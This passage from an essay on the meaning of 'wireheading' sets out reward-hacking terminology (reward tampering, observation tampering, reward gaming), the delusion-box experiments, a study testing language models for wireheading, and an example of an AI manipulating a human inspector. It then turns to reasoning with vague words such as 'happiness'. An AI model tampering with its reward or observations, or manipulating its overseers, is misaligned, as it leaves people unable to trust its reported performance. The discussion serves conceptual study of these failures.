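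Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, discusses an earlier paper in which Ring and Orseau gave learning agents a "delusion box" that could increase the reward they observed. Hibbard regards this as a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats, but notes that the analogy can't be as precise for AI agents that have no reward signal.

#### Everitt's alternative

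In a comment on Armstrong's definition, Tom Everitt said he had moved away from the word "wireheading". His broadest category is reward hacking, in which the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance. He divides this into reward tampering and reward gaming. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in how the reward is computed without changing the computation. He divides tampering further by whether the agent interferes with its reward function, its observations, or the preferences of the person giving feedback.

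These terms are clearer because they describe what the agent interfered with. The false barometer readings are observation tampering, and the boat in *CoastRunners* was gaming its reward, since it left the scoring system alone. Everitt's terms still require some judgement about value, because someone has to say what "true performance" is. The researchers and the inspector would disagree about that, but they could agree that the AI had manipulated the inspector, and then argue about whether it should have.

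Many researchers still use the older word, "wireheading". Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply it to agents that manipulate the measurement process instead of improving at the task, and they test two language models for it. They explain what they mean, so a careful reader will not be misled. But an argument about electrodes can mislead readers if it uses a result about wireheading from a paper like this.

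### Reasoning well with vague words

Someone might object that this procedure would rule out most conversation, since nearly every word is vague and people routinely reason with vague words. For example, a builder can warn tall visitors about a low beam without deciding exactly how many centimetres make a person tall.

An argument that relies on the word "happiness" doesn't need to define it if the conclusion concerns only clear cases. Suppose a hospital manager argues that unhappy nurses tend to resign, that the new night shifts are making the nurses unhappy, and that the hospital will therefore lose staff. By "unhappy" she means that the nurses feel miserable, dislike their working lives and say so. These usually go together among tired nurses, so she doesn't need to choose one of them as the definition of unhappiness.

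An argument can also be sound about a very strange case if every meaning of "happiness" gives the same answer. Imagine an implant that makes a patient crave the current without enjoying it. She is anxious all day, hates her life, and wishes she had never had the operation. She isn't happy on any of the meanings in the table, so the ministry can refuse to count her as a success without settling what happiness is. Oscar and Ruth are happy on some meanings but not on others, so an official who wants to rely on the word has to say which meaning he is using and defend the premises again.
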